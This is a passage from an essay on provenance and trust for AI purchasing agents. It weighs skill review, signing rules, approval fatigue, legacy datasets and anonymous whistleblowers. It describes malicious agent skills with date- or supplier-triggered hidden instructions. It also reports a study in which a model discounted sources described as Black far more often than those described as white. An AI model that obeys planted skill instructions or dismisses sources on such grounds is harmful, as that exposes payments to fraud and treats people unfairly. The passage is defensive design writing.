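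The agent continues to reconcile invoices with its existing method while someone examines the skill. A scanner checks it first, then an employee reads the instructions. The manufacturer can also run the skill in an isolated environment on copies of last month's invoices and compare the results with matches its staff have already confirmed. Success on old invoices doesn't rule out an instruction that activates only on a certain date or for one supplier, so the employee still needs to read the text. If everything looks right, the employee pins that version and allows it to suggest matches, but gives it no access to payments.

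The manufacturer loses some time and may miss a few good prices. But under this approach, a missing record can't lead directly to a payment, even if the model treats all its input as true.

### Lost usefulness and tired reviewers

Refusing every unsigned item would be much more disruptive. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are malicious and only honest publishers sign. Refusing unsigned items would block all 100 malicious items, along with 9,405 honest ones if 5% of honest items are signed, or 495 if 95% are. So ActiveState's rule becomes more attractive as signing spreads. It already makes sense for code on a payment server, where a company needs few packages and can be selective.

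Limiting authority preserves more of the value but creates requests for approval, and people who receive too many will stop reading them. Tanaka and colleagues cite two earlier studies of a similar problem with software-update tools. In one, developers accepted only about a third of automated update proposals. In the other, many notifications took up attention without a matching benefit. Neither study measured approvals for an agent's actions, so it remains unknown how many requests a purchasing team can receive before it stops paying attention.

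The manufacturer can limit the number of approval requests by asking only when an important value changes. If it pays 400 invoices a month and five have new bank details, its staff need to make five calls. Each request should show the old account, the new one, where the new one came from and which number to call. Bundling the five changes into one approval would save time but would also let a false account pass among four genuine ones. If nobody responds, the software should treat the request as refused.

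### Data from before anyone kept records

Many useful datasets are older than today's provenance standards, and their creators may have died or closed their companies. Refusing these datasets would discard a lot of good information through no fault of their publishers. A recipient can hash such a dataset, have a trusted service timestamp the hash, and record who supplied the copy. From then on it can detect changes, although it can't show what happened to the data before that.

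A blanket exemption for old items would be easy to abuse, since an attacker can put any date on a file. An attacker with stolen publishing credentials might also add a malicious file to an old, trusted release. The exemption should therefore apply only to exact files that the recipient already held, or that an independent archive can show existed before a cutoff date. Comparing copies from several archives would help if the archives obtained them separately.

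An agent should limit how it uses an old dataset, even an authentic one. A table of steel prices from 2009 could help an employee understand long-term trends, but a purchasing agent shouldn't place an order based on it.

### Sources with good reason to hide

People sometimes remove provenance for safety. C2PA gives the example of a human rights defender who films police violence. A human rights organisation checks the footage, then removes the information that identifies the defender while keeping a verifiable record of the rest. The organisation's reputation partly replaces the missing name. A recipient that insisted on knowing the original source would either lose the evidence or put the defender in danger.

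An institution can't always vouch for such a source, and may be the one hiding the problem. Schuster and colleagues note that marginalised people can be more credible than institutions on some subjects, though the models they tested generally favoured institutions. Letting a model choose which sources to consider can also introduce prejudice. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model declined to consider a source described as Black 46% of the time and one described as white 9% of the time, even though the prompt gave both the same reliability.

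Suppose an anonymous worker at a supplier warns a manufacturer's purchasing agent that the supplier has been falsifying safety tests on its bolts. The agent should pass the full warning to a person, whatever it thinks of the source. The manufacturer can test a few bolts from its own warehouse, which would be better evidence than the worker's name. The agent shouldn't automatically cancel the contract, because a competitor could send the same warning. A short delay to the next order may be justified if the bolts hold up something heavy, but someone should limit the delay so that repeated anonymous messages can't shut the supplier out indefinitely.
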